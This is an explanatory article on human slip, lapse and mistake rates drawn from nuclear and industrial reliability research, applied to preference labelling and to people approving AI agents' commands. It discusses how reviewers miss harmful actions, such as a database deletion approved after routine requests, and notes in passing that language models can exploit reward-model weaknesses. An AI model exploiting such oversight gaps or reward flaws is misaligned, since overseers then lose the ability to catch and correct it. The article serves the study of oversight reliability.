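# Human slip rates and the limits they set on AI feedback and oversight

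## What slips are and why they matter for training and supervising AI

A slip is an action that differs from what the person intended, such as pressing the wrong button. Slips matter for artificial intelligence because developers train AI systems on people's choices between responses and rely on people to approve or refuse actions that these systems propose, such as running a command on a company's servers.

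People who train or supervise AI can easily make mistakes even when they know enough and mean well. An annotator, a person paid to compare responses, reads two answers, prefers response A and clicks B. A developer has spent the afternoon approving permission requests from a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software. The next request is for a command that deletes a database, and the developer approves it without reading it. If asked a minute later, the annotator would still choose A, and the developer would say that the database should not have been deleted.

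### Slips, lapses and mistakes

The usual way of sorting such errors comes from the psychologist James Reason. *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of his 2008 book *The Human Contribution*, starts from what the person meant to do. If the action did not go as planned, the error is a slip or a lapse. If the action went as planned but failed to reach its goal because the plan was inadequate, the error is a mistake. In Reason's medical examples, a physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip, a nurse who delivers a dose late has had a lapse, and a junior doctor who does not know that kidney patients need an adjusted dose of a certain antibiotic has made a mistake.

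The line between slips and lapses is less firm. According to *What do family physicians consider an error*, a comparison of medical definitions, Reason originally tied slips to visible actions and failures of attention, and lapses to memory. Kelly and Boring (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a set of course slides for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, instead define a slip as doing the wrong thing and a lapse as leaving something out. Their definitions suit work at a screen better because they count both an unread line and a skipped step as lapses.

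In labelling, the click on B is a slip. *Micro-Behavioral Accidental Click Detection System for Preventing Slip-Based Human Error*, a paper on computer security, also classes unintended clicks as slips. An annotator who means to check the sources in both responses but forgets to check one of them has had a lapse. An annotator who reads both responses carefully and prefers the one with a false date, because they believe the date, has made a mistake.

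People who review an AI system's actions make the same kinds of errors. A reviewer who means to press "deny" but presses "approve" has made a slip. The developer who approved the deletion without reading it had a lapse, and so did any reviewer who came back from a phone call wrongly convinced that they had already checked which server the command would run on. Reason describes how people return from interruptions believing they were further along in a task than they were, and omit a step. A reviewer who reads every word but wrongly concludes that the command affects only a test copy has made a mistake.

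Slips and lapses are typical of skilled, routine work. Reason names three conditions that promote them: a habitual task in familiar surroundings, attention caught by something else, and a change in the plan or the surroundings. By his account, about 40 per cent of absent-minded slips are intrusions of strong habit, in which a person carries out a well-practised sequence of actions meant for another occasion. In 1982 a bus driver in Wales took a double-decker along a route he normally drove in a single-decker. A low railway bridge tore off the top deck, and six people died. The driver told the inquest that it had not been in his mind that he was driving a double-decker.

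A developer who has approved thirty harmless commands and then meets a destructive one is in much the same position, because the routine is right for every case but this one. Reason's conditions for overlooking a defect also apply, including being tired, being in a hurry, and not expecting a problem there.

Investigators can infer little about the size of an error from the harm it caused. Reason warns against assuming that a fatal error must have been a monumental blunder. He contrasts switching on the kettle instead of the toaster with an operator's action slip at Chernobyl in 1986, which could not have caused the explosion by itself but was a necessary part of the chain of events that did.

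### How analysts put a number on human error

Human reliability analysis is the attempt to predict how often people will err at a defined task. It was first applied to weapons, though most of its methods now serve the nuclear power industry. *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis* (Boring, 2012) traces it to reliability work of the 1950s and to Alan Swain of Sandia Laboratories, who presented the first formal method in 1962. Through the 1960s, Swain and his colleagues collected data on human performance, mainly to support nuclear weapons assembly. A 1975 reactor safety study applied the method to power plants, and the full handbook followed in 1983, four years after the Three Mile Island accident.

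The basic quantity is the human error probability:

$$\text{human error probability} = \frac{\text{number of errors}}{\text{number of opportunities for error}}$$

The main difficulty in measuring error rates is choosing the denominator. Suppose a reviewer approves 1,000 requests without reading any, and one of them is harmful. The reviewer's error rate is only 0.1% across all requests, but 100% across harmful ones. For supervising AI, the useful figure is the miss rate, the share of harmful actions that a reviewer approves.

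An analyst usually breaks the task into parts, gives each part a nominal error rate, adjusts that rate for working conditions, and combines the results. These conditions, such as time pressure, distraction or a badly designed screen, are called performance-influencing factors.

Kelly and Boring show the last step with a small example from a plant. The operators fail if they do not restore signal power (probability 0.01), do not restore control power (0.01), or leave open both of the two valves they should close. The analyst adds the probabilities of alternative failures and multiplies those that must happen together. The probabilities of missing the valves are 0.01 and 0.5, which gives 0.005 for missing both and 0.025 for failing the whole task. An analyst would enter a figure as high as 0.5 if missing one valve made missing the other likely, which is called dependence. If the misses were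 independent, with a probability of 0.01 each, the operators would miss both valves once in 10,000 attempts instead of once in 200.

Two methods appear throughout this literature. In Swain's Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), an analyst looks up each small step in tables of error probabilities, corrects for stress, experience and dependence, and adds up the probabilities of the paths to failure. In the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), an analyst matches the task to one of nine generic types and multiplies that type's nominal error rate by factors for whichever of 38 error-producing conditions apply.

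Bell and Holroyd (2009), in *Review of human reliability assessment methods*, give a worked HEART calculation. The task is to return a system to its original state, or shift it to a new one, by following a procedure with some checking, and its nominal rate is 0.003. Three conditions apply: the operator is inexperienced, the task calls for a technique opposite to the usual one, and the operator misjudges the risk. Each condition has a maximum multiplier, and the analyst judges what proportion of it is present:

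$$\text{factor} = (\text{maximum multiplier} - 1) \times \text{proportion} + 1$$

Inexperience has a maximum of 3 and a judged proportion of 0.4, so its factor is 1.8. The other two factors are 6 and 3.4. The failure probability is therefore 0.003 × 1.8 × 6 × 3.4, or about 0.11, which means an action that fails three times in a thousand under good conditions fails about one time in nine under these conditions.

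Some of the multipliers apply directly to approving AI actions. Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, checked the method against three decades of research and put the multipliers at about 11 for time pressure, up to 4 for distraction and about 1.4 for boredom. A reviewer under half of the worst time pressure would get a factor of 6. Bell and Williams also point out that almost nobody has quantified the effect of tasks with little intrinsic meaning. Clicking through permission requests would be a good example of such a task.

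These numbers are rough. HPOG's *Human reliability analysis*, an industry briefing note, gives an average failure probability of 0.16 for a complex task requiring a high level of comprehension and skill. Multiplying that by 11 for time pressure gives a result above 1, so the analyst has to record failure as certain. Bell and Holroyd note that two assessors using HEART can reach very different figures for the same task.

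Still, the methods have some predictive power. Bell and Holroyd describe a 1997 validation study in which thirty practitioners each estimated the error probabilities of thirty tasks for which the researchers knew the true values. Ten used THERP, ten used HEART and ten used a third method. The estimates correlated significantly with the true values for all three methods, and no method did better than the others. That is enough to justify using the methods' general approach in AI work, but hardly their exact figures, which come from control rooms and factories.

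### How a click becomes part of a model

The annotator's click enters an AI system through reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard procedure. Developers start with a language model that has learned to predict text and train it further on good answers written by people. They then show annotators pairs of responses to the same prompt and record which one each annotator judged better. Each record is a preference label. Developers collect labels in this form because comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one.

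The labels train a second model, the reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, the probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. A difference of 2 gives 0.88 and a difference of 5 gives 0.993. Only the difference counts, so adding ten points to both scores changes nothing.

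Developers train the reward model to assign the scores that make the full set of recorded labels most probable. They then adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring responses. They add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because the language model can raise its scores by exploiting weaknesses in the reward model instead of getting better. Some newer methods, the best known being direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model but still learn from preference data.

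The formula does allow for inconsistent choices. At a score difference of 2, it predicts that 12 labels in 100 will go to the lower-scored response. This share shrinks towards zero as the difference grows, which would be right if people wavered only between responses of similar quality. But people can also press the wrong button when one response is plainly better.

### Four sources of wrong or conflicting labels

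Liu and colleagues call human feedback "noisy, subjective, and heterogeneous", which covers several different things. One of their examples comes from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements on AI responses. The prompt asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another answered that it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and advised checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the Ramaphosa answer.

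Suppose the annotator had chosen the answer that named Zuma. They might have meant to click the other answer, which would be a slip. They might have believed that Zuma was still in office, which would be a mistake. Or they might have been clicking the first answer in every pair to get through the batch, which would be careless work. Real disagreement is hard to imagine on this question, but it would readily arise if both answers had named Ramaphosa and only one had included the advice about checking. Some people find such advice helpful and others find it tiresome, and neither group is wrong.

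The dataset would hold the same record in every case, and someone would have to ask the annotator what they thought to tell the cases apart. The flip rate is the share of labels that record the opposite of the annotator's considered judgement. It includes slips but not honest disagreements, where the label matches the judgement. The label from the annotator who believed in Zuma also matched their judgement, but the judgement was wrong. A careless annotator may have formed no judgement at all, and will pick the better answer about half the time by luck.

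Of these four, only slips might have a floor, a rate that people can't get below however hard they try. People make fewer mistakes when they know more. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, calls training based on good procedures the key to avoiding mistakes, and an annotator who can look up the president of South Africa will stop getting that question wrong. Careless work is closest to what HSE calls a violation, a deliberate departure from the procedure, usually by someone who wants to get the job done. Better pay, spot checks or a more sensible workload can change that choice, and an employer can stop using annotators who never read. Disagreement can be permanent, but it isn't error, so it doesn't limit how low the error rate can go.

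Slips remain when all of this has gone well. HSE states that training cannot eliminate slips and lapses, which are common in the practised tasks that no longer need concentration. Reason calls absent-mindedness the penalty for being skilled. Drawing on brain research, *Errors and Action Monitoring* argues that errors are part of normal human brain function, since the brain has specific mechanisms for taking them into account at different stages of processing. Kelly and Boring tell their students, most of whom would deal with nuclear regulation, that the temptation to drive estimated error probabilities ever lower is "not realistic".

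None of this proves that slip rates have a floor or shows where it would be. HSE adds that better design can make slips less likely, but only measured error rates can show by how much. HSE also concedes that the categories blur in practice. Tiredness at the end of a long session is best treated as a condition that raises the rate of slips and lapses, since a rested annotator using the same screen would make fewer of them.

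### Many labels and single approvals

In training, random slips largely cancel out. Suppose all annotators prefer accurate answers but mislabel one comparison in twenty, for reasons unrelated to the responses. In a thousand comparisons between an accurate answer and an inaccurate one, roughly 950 labels will still favour the accurate answer. A reward model trained on all of them will learn the preference, and with more labels, the proportion of wrong ones will vary less by chance.

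The condition about reasons matters most here. Reason lists the belief that errors are random among the myths about human error. British studies of trains passing signals at danger found that a relatively small number of signals accounted for a very large proportion of the cases, which suggested to him that the problem was more the signals' visibility and placement than the drivers. Labelling screens could cause errors in a similar way. If a screen always put the longer response beside the button that people tend to hit by accident, slips would bias the reward model towards long answers, and collecting more labels on the same screen would strengthen that bias. Shuffling the positions would stop the slips from favouring long answers and leave only harmless noise.

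When one person reviews a proposed action and approves it by mistake, the command runs, and correct refusals of other actions do not undo the damage. Repetition helps in training, where other labels can offset a wrong one, but here it creates more chances for a harmful action to get through. Suppose a reviewer misses 1 in 100 harmful actions, a figure chosen for easy arithmetic and not taken from approval studies. If the misses are independent, the probability that at least one of 100 harmful actions gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

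Recovery, which means noticing and correcting an error before it has consequences, can still help. Kelly and Boring observe that people catch many of their own errors and that safety systems catch others. The time available for recovery depends on the job. A wrong preference label can sit in a dataset for weeks before anyone trains on it, but the deletion command starts as soon as the developer approves it, and after that the only remedy is a backup.

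## The lowest human error rates that have been measured

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses data on how often trained people fail at simple tasks to estimate the risk of reactor accidents. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, a draft report by NRC staff members Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, compiles error rates from power plants, training simulators, air traffic control, offshore drilling and laboratory experiments. One of its 27 tables covers the lowest error probability, which is measured when no known adverse condition is present, so any minimum slip rate should appear there.

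The NRC published the final version as *The Integrated Human Event Analysis System* (2025) and followed it six months later with *A Human Error Handbook and Verification of IDHEAS-DATA* (2025). The figures below come from the draft. Xing and colleagues warn that nobody has independently verified the entries in its data tables and advise analysts to check them before use.

### What counts as a lowest rate

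*Use of IDHEAS to Generalize Human Performance Data* (Xing and Chang, 2018) describes the ideal data for an analyst. The same people would repeat the same task thousands of times in an identical setting, then do the same in every other possible setting. Real data fall far short of that, so the IDHEAS-DATA draft requires only that no known performance-influencing factor is present to any great extent and that people have performed the task often enough to make the error rate statistically reliable.

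Xing and colleagues add four conditions that a source would ideally meet as well:

- The people had enough time.
- They checked their own work, and a colleague or supervisor checked it too.
- The rate covers one kind of failure in one task, so that misreading a dial does not get mixed up with turning the wrong knob.
- The rate counts errors before anyone has had a chance to correct them.

They concede that "hardly any data source" meets all of these criteria, so they accepted sources that met the two requirements and noted which of the four conditions each source did not meet.

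These rates assume that a colleague checks the work, so they are lower than the rates of people who work alone, as annotators and developers who approve an agent's commands often do. Where a source lacked such a check, Xing and colleagues divided its error rate by 5 to estimate what the rate would have been with one. Multiplying a lowest error probability of 1 in 10,000 by 5 gives about 5 in 10,000 for a person without a checker, though the factor of 5 is only an initial estimate.

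### From 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000

The draft divides tasks by the kind of thinking they need. The ranges below come from its data, and the last column gives the values the NRC staff then adopted for their own method of analysing events.

| Part of the task | Error rates in the data | Value adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Detection, such as noticing an alarm or reading a meter | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
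| Execution, such as operating a switch | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Understanding, such as diagnosing a fault | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Decision-making | about 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |

All four parts occur when someone supervises an AI system. A reviewer has to notice the dangerous option in a line of code, work out what the command would do, decide whether to allow it, and press the right button. If the ranges carry over, pressing the button is among the most reliable parts of the job, and a reviewer would misunderstand a command about ten times as often as they pressed "approve" by accident.

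The figure for decisions is the least well supported. Few experiments make people repeat the same decision thousands of times, and accident records rarely separate bad decisions from other errors. Most of the evidence comes from SACADA, a database of errors that plant operators make in simulator training. In standard scenarios, operators made 24 errors in 4,691 decisions, or about 1 in 195. The adopted value is one fifth of that rate.

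The adopted value for detection is also lower than the measured error rates behind it. Xing and colleagues worked from twelve entries. Operators in simulator training failed to detect 4 of 1,872 alarms and made errors in 3 of 870 indicator checks. Military personnel misread meters at a rate of 5 in 10,000, over more than 10,000 trials. The only two entries that started at 1 in 10,000 were engineering judgements, or expert estimates.

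To estimate the lowest rate, Xing and colleagues divided each of these figures by factors for conditions that were less than ideal, such as 5 for the lack of a colleague's check and 5 to 10 for a complicated task. The adjusted rates ran from about 1 in 11,000 to 1 in 1,400, and the researchers chose 1 in 10,000, near the lower end. That figure is a reasonable inference about how people would perform under ideal conditions, but no one measured that rate in any of the twelve entries.

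Xing and colleagues, who specialize in human error, also made an arithmetic slip in the draft's table of human errors. One of the twelve entries is an error rate for text editing, 5 in 1,000, which they divide by 10 and record as 2 in 10,000 instead of 5 in 10,000. The slip makes little difference, since they took their value from the bottom of the range.

### Counts from German power plants

The best counts of simple errors come from two papers by Preischl and Hellmich, which Xing and colleagues draw on heavily. German plant operators must report certain events to the authorities. Preischl and Hellmich took the human errors in those reports and worked out how many times staff had performed each task, a number that is needed to calculate an error rate but is usually missing from accident records.

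| Error | Errors | Times performed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting to plug a pin back in, in a control cabinet | 1 | 15,200 | 1 in 15,200 |
| Forgetting to operate a valve, as one step of a sequence | 1 | 1,470 | 1 in 1,470 |
| Selecting the wrong control on a panel, with similar ones in reach | 7 | 8,058 | 1 in 1,151 |
| Misremembering professional knowledge | 2 | 2,088 | 1 in 1,044 |
| Skipping a step in a frequent sequence of tasks | 3 | 3,067 | 1 in 1,022 |
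| Selecting the wrong control on a panel with colour coding and diagrams | 4 | 1,958 | 1 in 490 |
| Failing to read one instruction in a written procedure | 0 | 2,010 | no errors |

These people were well trained and usually had enough time, and most of the rates are close to 1 in 1,000. Part of that agreement comes from how the data were collected. Tasks presumably entered the records mostly because something had gone wrong, and one error in a task that staff have performed 1,470 times necessarily gives a rate not far from 1 in 1,000. The wrong-control figure is the most reliable because it is based on seven errors. Even so, seven errors in 8,058 operations are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 2,900 to 1 in 560. The range for the pin, which had only one error, is far wider, from about 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 2,700.

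Nobody failed to read an instruction in 2,010 readings, and the draft lists a second task, adjusting a setting with push-buttons, with the same count of zero. That does not mean the error rate was zero. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ independent attempts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

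For 2,010 attempts the upper limit is about 0.0015, or 1 in 670, so the true rate of unread instructions could be higher than the rate for wrong controls. By the same formula, showing that a rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 consecutive attempts without an error. A reviewer who handled 200 requests a day would need 150 working days, and after a single slip would have to start again with a larger target.

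The German figures probably understate how often people slipped. If someone reaches for the wrong switch but notices and moves their hand, the error goes unreported. Xing and colleagues point out that the reporting system may have missed some errors for this reason. If staff caught half of their wrong selections in time, the real slip rate would be twice the recorded one. An approval that takes effect at once leaves no time for correction, so the relevant rate is the one before correction.

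### Typing, bank checks and buttons on a screen

Labelling is office work, and a few of the tasks in the draft resemble it more than working with valves does. The text-editing rate of 5 errors per 1,000 words comes from a 1975 study of typing by Schoonard and Boies. Bank machine operators made 3 errors per 10,000 checks. Plant crews using on-screen controls in a simulator left out 5 of 1,281 operations, about 1 in 256. People made about 2 speech errors per 1,000 words when talking.

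The typing error rate is about seventeen times the bank rate, though both jobs involve practised handwork at a machine. Part of the gap comes from the units, since a word takes several keystrokes, any of which can be wrong. A preference label usually takes one click, which suggests an error rate closer to the bank's. But a bank has reasons to design its machines and train its staff for accuracy, and a labelling company may care more about speed.

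Overlooking something in a text is a different failure from mistyping it. Kelly and Boring demonstrate overlooking to their students with the phrase "Paris in the the spring", printed over three lines so that each "the" falls on a separate line. Readers tend to see the phrase they expect. The exercise doesn't measure how often they make this error, but it shows why a reviewer can look straight at a doubled or altered word in a command and miss it.

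Another entry in the draft, a go/no-go experiment, resembles an approval screen more closely than any typing task does. People respond to one signal and hold back at another. With an X for "go" and an O for "no-go", they were wrong 4% of the time. When the stop signal was rare, so that they had to override the habit of going, they were wrong 17.7% of the time. These experiments generally call for quick responses, and a reviewer can take longer. But the developer made the same sort of error in approving a deletion after thirty harmless requests, and such errors were far more common in the experiment than 1 in 1,000.

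### What raises the rate

Long messages are a good example of how quickly reliability can fall. Air traffic controllers radio instructions to pilots, who repeat them back from memory. Prinzo and colleagues analysed thousands of these transmissions, and Xing and colleagues reproduce the error rates:

| Key messages in one transmission | Readback errors |
|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6% |
| 8 | 5% |
| 11 | 11% |
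| 15 | 23% |
| 17 | 32% |
| more than 20 | over 50% |

A longer transmission offers more chances for error, but that explains only part of the rise. If the percentages are shares of transmissions and pilots had been equally reliable on every message, the error rate would have risen from 3.6% at 5 messages to about 12% at 17. The rest of the rise presumably reflects the strain on memory. Flying experience did not correlate with the error rate. An annotator comparing two long answers is helped by having the text on the screen, but still has to remember the first answer while reading the second.

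Interruptions make lapses more common, but not slips. Altmann and colleagues had people carry out a memorised sequence of steps on a computer and interrupted them for different lengths of time. People lost their place (a lapse) 2% of the time without an interruption, 4% after a 3-second interruption, 10% after 13 seconds and 14% after 22 seconds. They performed the right step wrongly (a slip) about 2% of the time, however long the interruption. A chat message that arrives halfway through a command therefore makes a reviewer more likely to lose their place in it, but no more likely to misclick.

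Time pressure also affects thinking more than handling. Leon and Revelle gave 120 college students a hundred geometric analogies. In the relaxed condition there was no time limit. In the other, the experimenters told the students that each problem would soon disappear and would count as an error if they had not solved it. Only a fifth of the problems actually disappeared, and the students had enough time for those. The threat alone raised errors on the simplest problems from 1.2% to 4.6%, and on the most complex from 8.3% to 37.5%. Most of these errors were mistakes of reasoning. Szalma and colleagues reviewed 125 studies and found that time pressure reduced accuracy most in tasks that needed understanding or decisions, about half as much in perception, and hardly at all in physical execution.

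An annotator in a hurry will probably click as accurately as usual but compare the answers less well, so hurrying causes many more mistakes than slips.

Unfamiliarity has one of the largest effects on error rates. In the German plants, staff skipped a step 3 times in 3,067 when they performed the sequence often and once in 48 when they performed it rarely. They skipped a step once in 3 attempts at an extremely rare sequence, but that is too few attempts to give a reliable rate. Simulator training, which provides more data, shows the same pattern. Plant operators misdiagnosed 13 of 1,718 standard situations (under 1%) and 8 of 69 anomalous ones (nearly 12%). Among the requests seen by someone approving AI actions, the harmful ones are usually anomalous.

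In the studies that Xing and colleagues collected, doing two demanding things at once multiplied error rates by 10 to 40, compared with 2 to 10 for interruptions and at most 2 for ordinary distractions. Long stretches of close attention had a milder effect. Failures to detect a signal began to rise after 20 minutes and had roughly doubled by 40 minutes.

### Working out a rate for one approval

SPAR-H, which the NRC commonly uses, multiplies a nominal rate by factors for the working conditions, much as HEART does. It suits approvals well because it treats thinking and acting separately. In the table that Kelly and Boring teach from, the nominal error probability is 0.01 for a diagnosis and 0.001 for an action. The figure for actions agrees with the German counts.

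For a reviewer who has to judge whether a command is safe and then press one of two buttons, SPAR-H's nominal error probabilities for the two steps add up to about 0.011. Suppose that the reviewer has barely enough time to read the command (a multiplier of 10), that the command is moderately complex (a multiplier of 2), and that the "approve" and "deny" buttons are small and close together (a multiplier of 10 for actions with poor ergonomics). The time multiplier applies only to the reading, because pressing a button takes almost no time.

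$$\text{misjudging the command: } 0.01 \times 10 \times 2 = 0.2$$

$$\text{pressing the wrong button: } 0.001 \times 10 = 0.01$$

The reviewer makes a mistake about one time in five, and the buttons cause only a twentieth of those mistakes. Moving the buttons apart would be easy and worth doing, but giving the reviewer enough time would help much more.

Multiplying the factors may overstate their combined effect. Xing and colleagues looked at more than two hundred papers in which researchers had varied two or more conditions separately and together. In most of them, the combined effect was close to the sum of the separate effects, and multiplying gave too high a figure. In this example, adding the increases would put the chance of misjudging the command at 0.11 instead of 0.2.

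The rule has exceptions, and one of the draft's examples seems to be among them. Pilots in a centrifuge misread 7% of instrument dials under moderate acceleration and fairly good light. Stronger acceleration alone raised the rate to 15%, and dim light alone raised it to 20%. With both, the pilots misread 45%. Adding the two increases to the original 7% gives 28%, while multiplying 7% by the factor by which each condition raised the rate gives 43%. Xing and colleagues suggest that the combined effect can exceed the sum when two conditions draw on the same limited mental capacity and one has nearly used it up.

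Multipliers estimated by experts also tend to be too high. Experts estimated that poor training multiplies execution errors by about ten, while plant records and experiments show a factor of two to five. HEART's maximum multiplier of 11 for time pressure also looks too high. In the data that Xing and colleagues collected, time pressure and stress raised detection errors by a factor of 1.2 to 2 and errors of understanding by a factor of 1.5 to 7.

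### Is the remaining rate irreducible?

There is a case that human error rates cannot be reduced below some minimum. The people in these studies were often professionals doing familiar work with adequate time, and they still pressed wrong buttons and skipped steps. Where studies recorded no errors, there were too few attempts to rule out an ordinary error rate. The pilots' readbacks show no clear benefit from more practice for people who are already practised. Analysts also assume a minimum. British guidance from 2007 on the limits of human error estimates, which Xing and colleagues cite, puts the lowest credible probability of a human failure at about 1 in 10,000.

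That limit is a judgement, however, and the same guidance supplies a figure of 1 in 100,000 for some offshore oil work. The methods have no such limit in their arithmetic. SPAR-H has multipliers below 1 for favourable conditions, including ample time, an obvious diagnosis, thorough training, good procedures, a good screen and good working practices. Applying the best value of each to a diagnosis gives

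$$0.01 \times 0.01 \times 0.1 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.000001$$

or one error in a million. Nothing in the measured rates for diagnosis comes near that. An analyst who imposes a minimum is guarding against a method that will otherwise produce any number the analyst likes, which is sensible. It isn't evidence that human beings stop improving at 1 in 10,000.

The counts are evidence against a single floor. German plant staff chose the wrong control once in 490 operations on one type of panel and forgot the pin once in 15,200. That thirtyfold difference is too large to be chance. The pin task was highly trained and had a favourable design, but it was also a different task, so the difference can't all be attributed to design. Comparing panels with each other would be a cleaner test, but they produced too few errors. Panels with colour coding and diagrams had 4 errors in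 1,958 operations, and panels with plain text labels had 3 in 2,630. Colour coding is unlikely to make people worse at finding a switch, and with so few errors the difference isn't evidence that it does.

Design can also remove the opportunity for a particular slip. If an approval screen has no button for deleting a database, nobody can press it by accident, which no amount of care by the reviewer could guarantee. The slip may still occur elsewhere, such as in the form the developer must now fill in to have the database deleted, but its rate there will depend on the form.

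Some published error rates are well below 1 in 10,000, but they measure the reliability of systems of several people, not of individuals. Air traffic controllers had about 800 operational errors in 40 million operations, or 1 in 50,000. That rate counts only the errors left after controllers, their colleagues and pilots had all had a chance to catch them. A system can therefore be more reliable than anyone who works in it, provided that its members do not all miss the same errors.

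None of these rates should be trusted much beyond its order of magnitude. Xing, Parry and colleagues (2017) designed a newer method for the NRC partly to reduce the kind of disagreement between analysts that HEART allows, but the problem persists. *IDHEAS Suite for Human Reliability Analysis* (Chang, 2024) lists guidance on error recovery and on the uncertainty of error probabilities as still under way or planned. In January 2025, analysts who had tried out the NRC's current method recommended improvements to it, according to an internal NRC memo (2025). *Expanding the Causal Logic Foundations of Human Reliability Analysis* (Levine, 2025) attributes the field's difficulties to a lack of validated models and data.

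The evidence suggests that, for a given task, screen and set of conditions, there is an error rate that trained, careful people do not get below by trying harder. Redesigning the task can lower that rate, and adding a deadline or a second simultaneous task can raise it many times over. For a practised click on a clear screen, about 1 in 1,000 is a fair working assumption until someone measures the rate on that screen. A company that wants to assume 1 in 10,000 should be able to show the 30,000 error-free attempts needed to support that figure.

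## How slips become wrong labels in preference data

An annotator can make a mistake at any step of a comparison, including the final click. If annotators press the wrong button once in 1,000 clicks, those misclicks alone will do little harm to a dataset. Adding the error rates of all the steps gives a rough error rate for a preference label. This is far lower than the rate at which annotators disagree with each other, so most conflicting labels must have other causes.

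### The steps in one comparison

An annotator who compares two responses goes through about seven steps. The rates below are assumptions based on the plant operators' error rates in the previous section.

| Step | Assumed error rate | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Read the prompt | 1 in 1,000 | Missing that the user asked for a short answer |
| Read response A | 1 in 1,000 | Skipping a line |
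| Read response B | 1 in 1,000 | Skipping a line |
| Notice the difference that matters | 1 in 1,000 | Overlooking that the two dates differ |
| Judge which response is better | 1 in 200 to 1 in 100 | Believing the false date |
| Match the judgement to a side | 1 in 1,000 | Remembering the better response as A when it was B |
| Click | 1 in 1,000 | Pressing the wrong button |

Six of the steps have a rate of 1 in 1,000. This is the high end of the range for detection and execution, chosen because annotators usually work without a colleague to check them. For judging, the seventh step, the lower rate is close to the rate at which plant operators made wrong decisions in simulator training, and the higher rate is the general figure for decisions. The seven rates add up to between 0.011 and 0.016, so an annotator would make at least one error in 1 to 2% of comparisons.

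Many of those errors would not flip the label. Believing the false date is a mistake, and the label still records what the annotator thought. An annotator who skips a line will often prefer the same response they would have preferred after reading it. Only the last two steps flip the label every time. If half of the errors in reading and noticing change the choice, the flip rate is

$$0.5 \times 4 \times 0.001 + 2 \times 0.001 = 0.004$$

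or 4 labels in 1,000.

The true rate could easily be higher. The trained operators often had to read only a single dial, while an annotator may read several hundred words on an unfamiliar subject, where any sentence can contain the detail that matters. If annotators were ten times worse than operators at reading and noticing, the flip rate would rise to 2.2%. A rate of 1 to 2% is therefore reasonable for all of a careful annotator's errors combined, and rather pessimistic for slips and lapses alone.

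### What agreement rates imply

Developers seldom know what an annotator meant to click, but they can give the same pair to two people and see whether the labels match. Suppose that two annotators always have the same considered judgement and that each flips a label at rate $e$, independently of the other. They disagree when exactly one of them flips:

$$P(\text{disagree}) = e(1-e) + (1-e)e = 2e(1-e)$$

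If $a$ is the share of pairs on which they agree, solving for $e$ gives

$$e = \frac{1 - \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}$$

Each annotator would have to flip about 16% of labels to bring agreement down to 73%, and about 25% to bring it down to 63%.

Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, released in 2022, contains about 160,000 training pairs in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful response. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its annotators. Wu's own participants matched the recorded labels 56.1% of the time, which would require a flip rate of about 33%.

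Agreement is much higher when the question is clearer. For *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when an AI system should apply what it remembers about a user, two annotators decided whether a stated preference applied in each of 400 situations, and agreed on 397. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), pairs of annotators decided whether a response broke a given rule, and agreed in 80 of 90 cases.

| Question | Agreement | Flip rate needed to explain it |
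|---|---|---|
| Does this preference apply here? (*PairPref*) | 99.25% | 0.4% |
| Does this response break the rule? (*EUDAIMONIA*) | 88.9% | 6% |
| Which response is better? (HH-RLHF, 2022) | 63% | 25% |

All three tasks involve reading a text and recording a choice, so if slips caused most of the disagreement, the implied rates should be similar. But the rate for the open-ended question is about sixty times the rate for the clearest one. That lower rate, 0.4%, happens to match the estimate from the seven steps, but with only three disagreements, the data fit any flip rate between about 0.1% and 1.1%. The formula also cannot detect cases in which both annotators made the same error.

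Slips matter even less when people disagree for other reasons, because a slip can also produce agreement by accident. If one annotator prefers A, the other prefers B and one of them misclicks, their labels match. Let $A$ be the agreement rate that two annotators would reach without any slips, and let $d = 2e(1-e)$. Observed agreement is then

$$a = A(1-d) + (1-A)d$$

With a flip rate of 1.5%, $d$ is about 0.03. Without any slips, the annotators in HH-RLHF would then have agreed on 63.8% of pairs, instead of the observed 63%.

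Close pairs explain much more of the disagreement between annotators. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people compared AI-generated research ideas and could declare a tie. Two annotators gave exactly the same answer 44% of the time and chose opposite sides 10% of the time. In most of the disagreements, one person had a preference and the other saw a tie. Without a tie option, annotators have to pick a side even when they see a tie. If both annotators are in effect choosing at random on the same 40% of pairs, they will disagree on 20% of all pairs without either making an error.

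### People who disagree with themselves

Differences in taste between people cannot explain why the same person chooses differently on another day. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, so they were well placed to judge what they wanted. Ten of them returned after three days and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 comparisons (68%).

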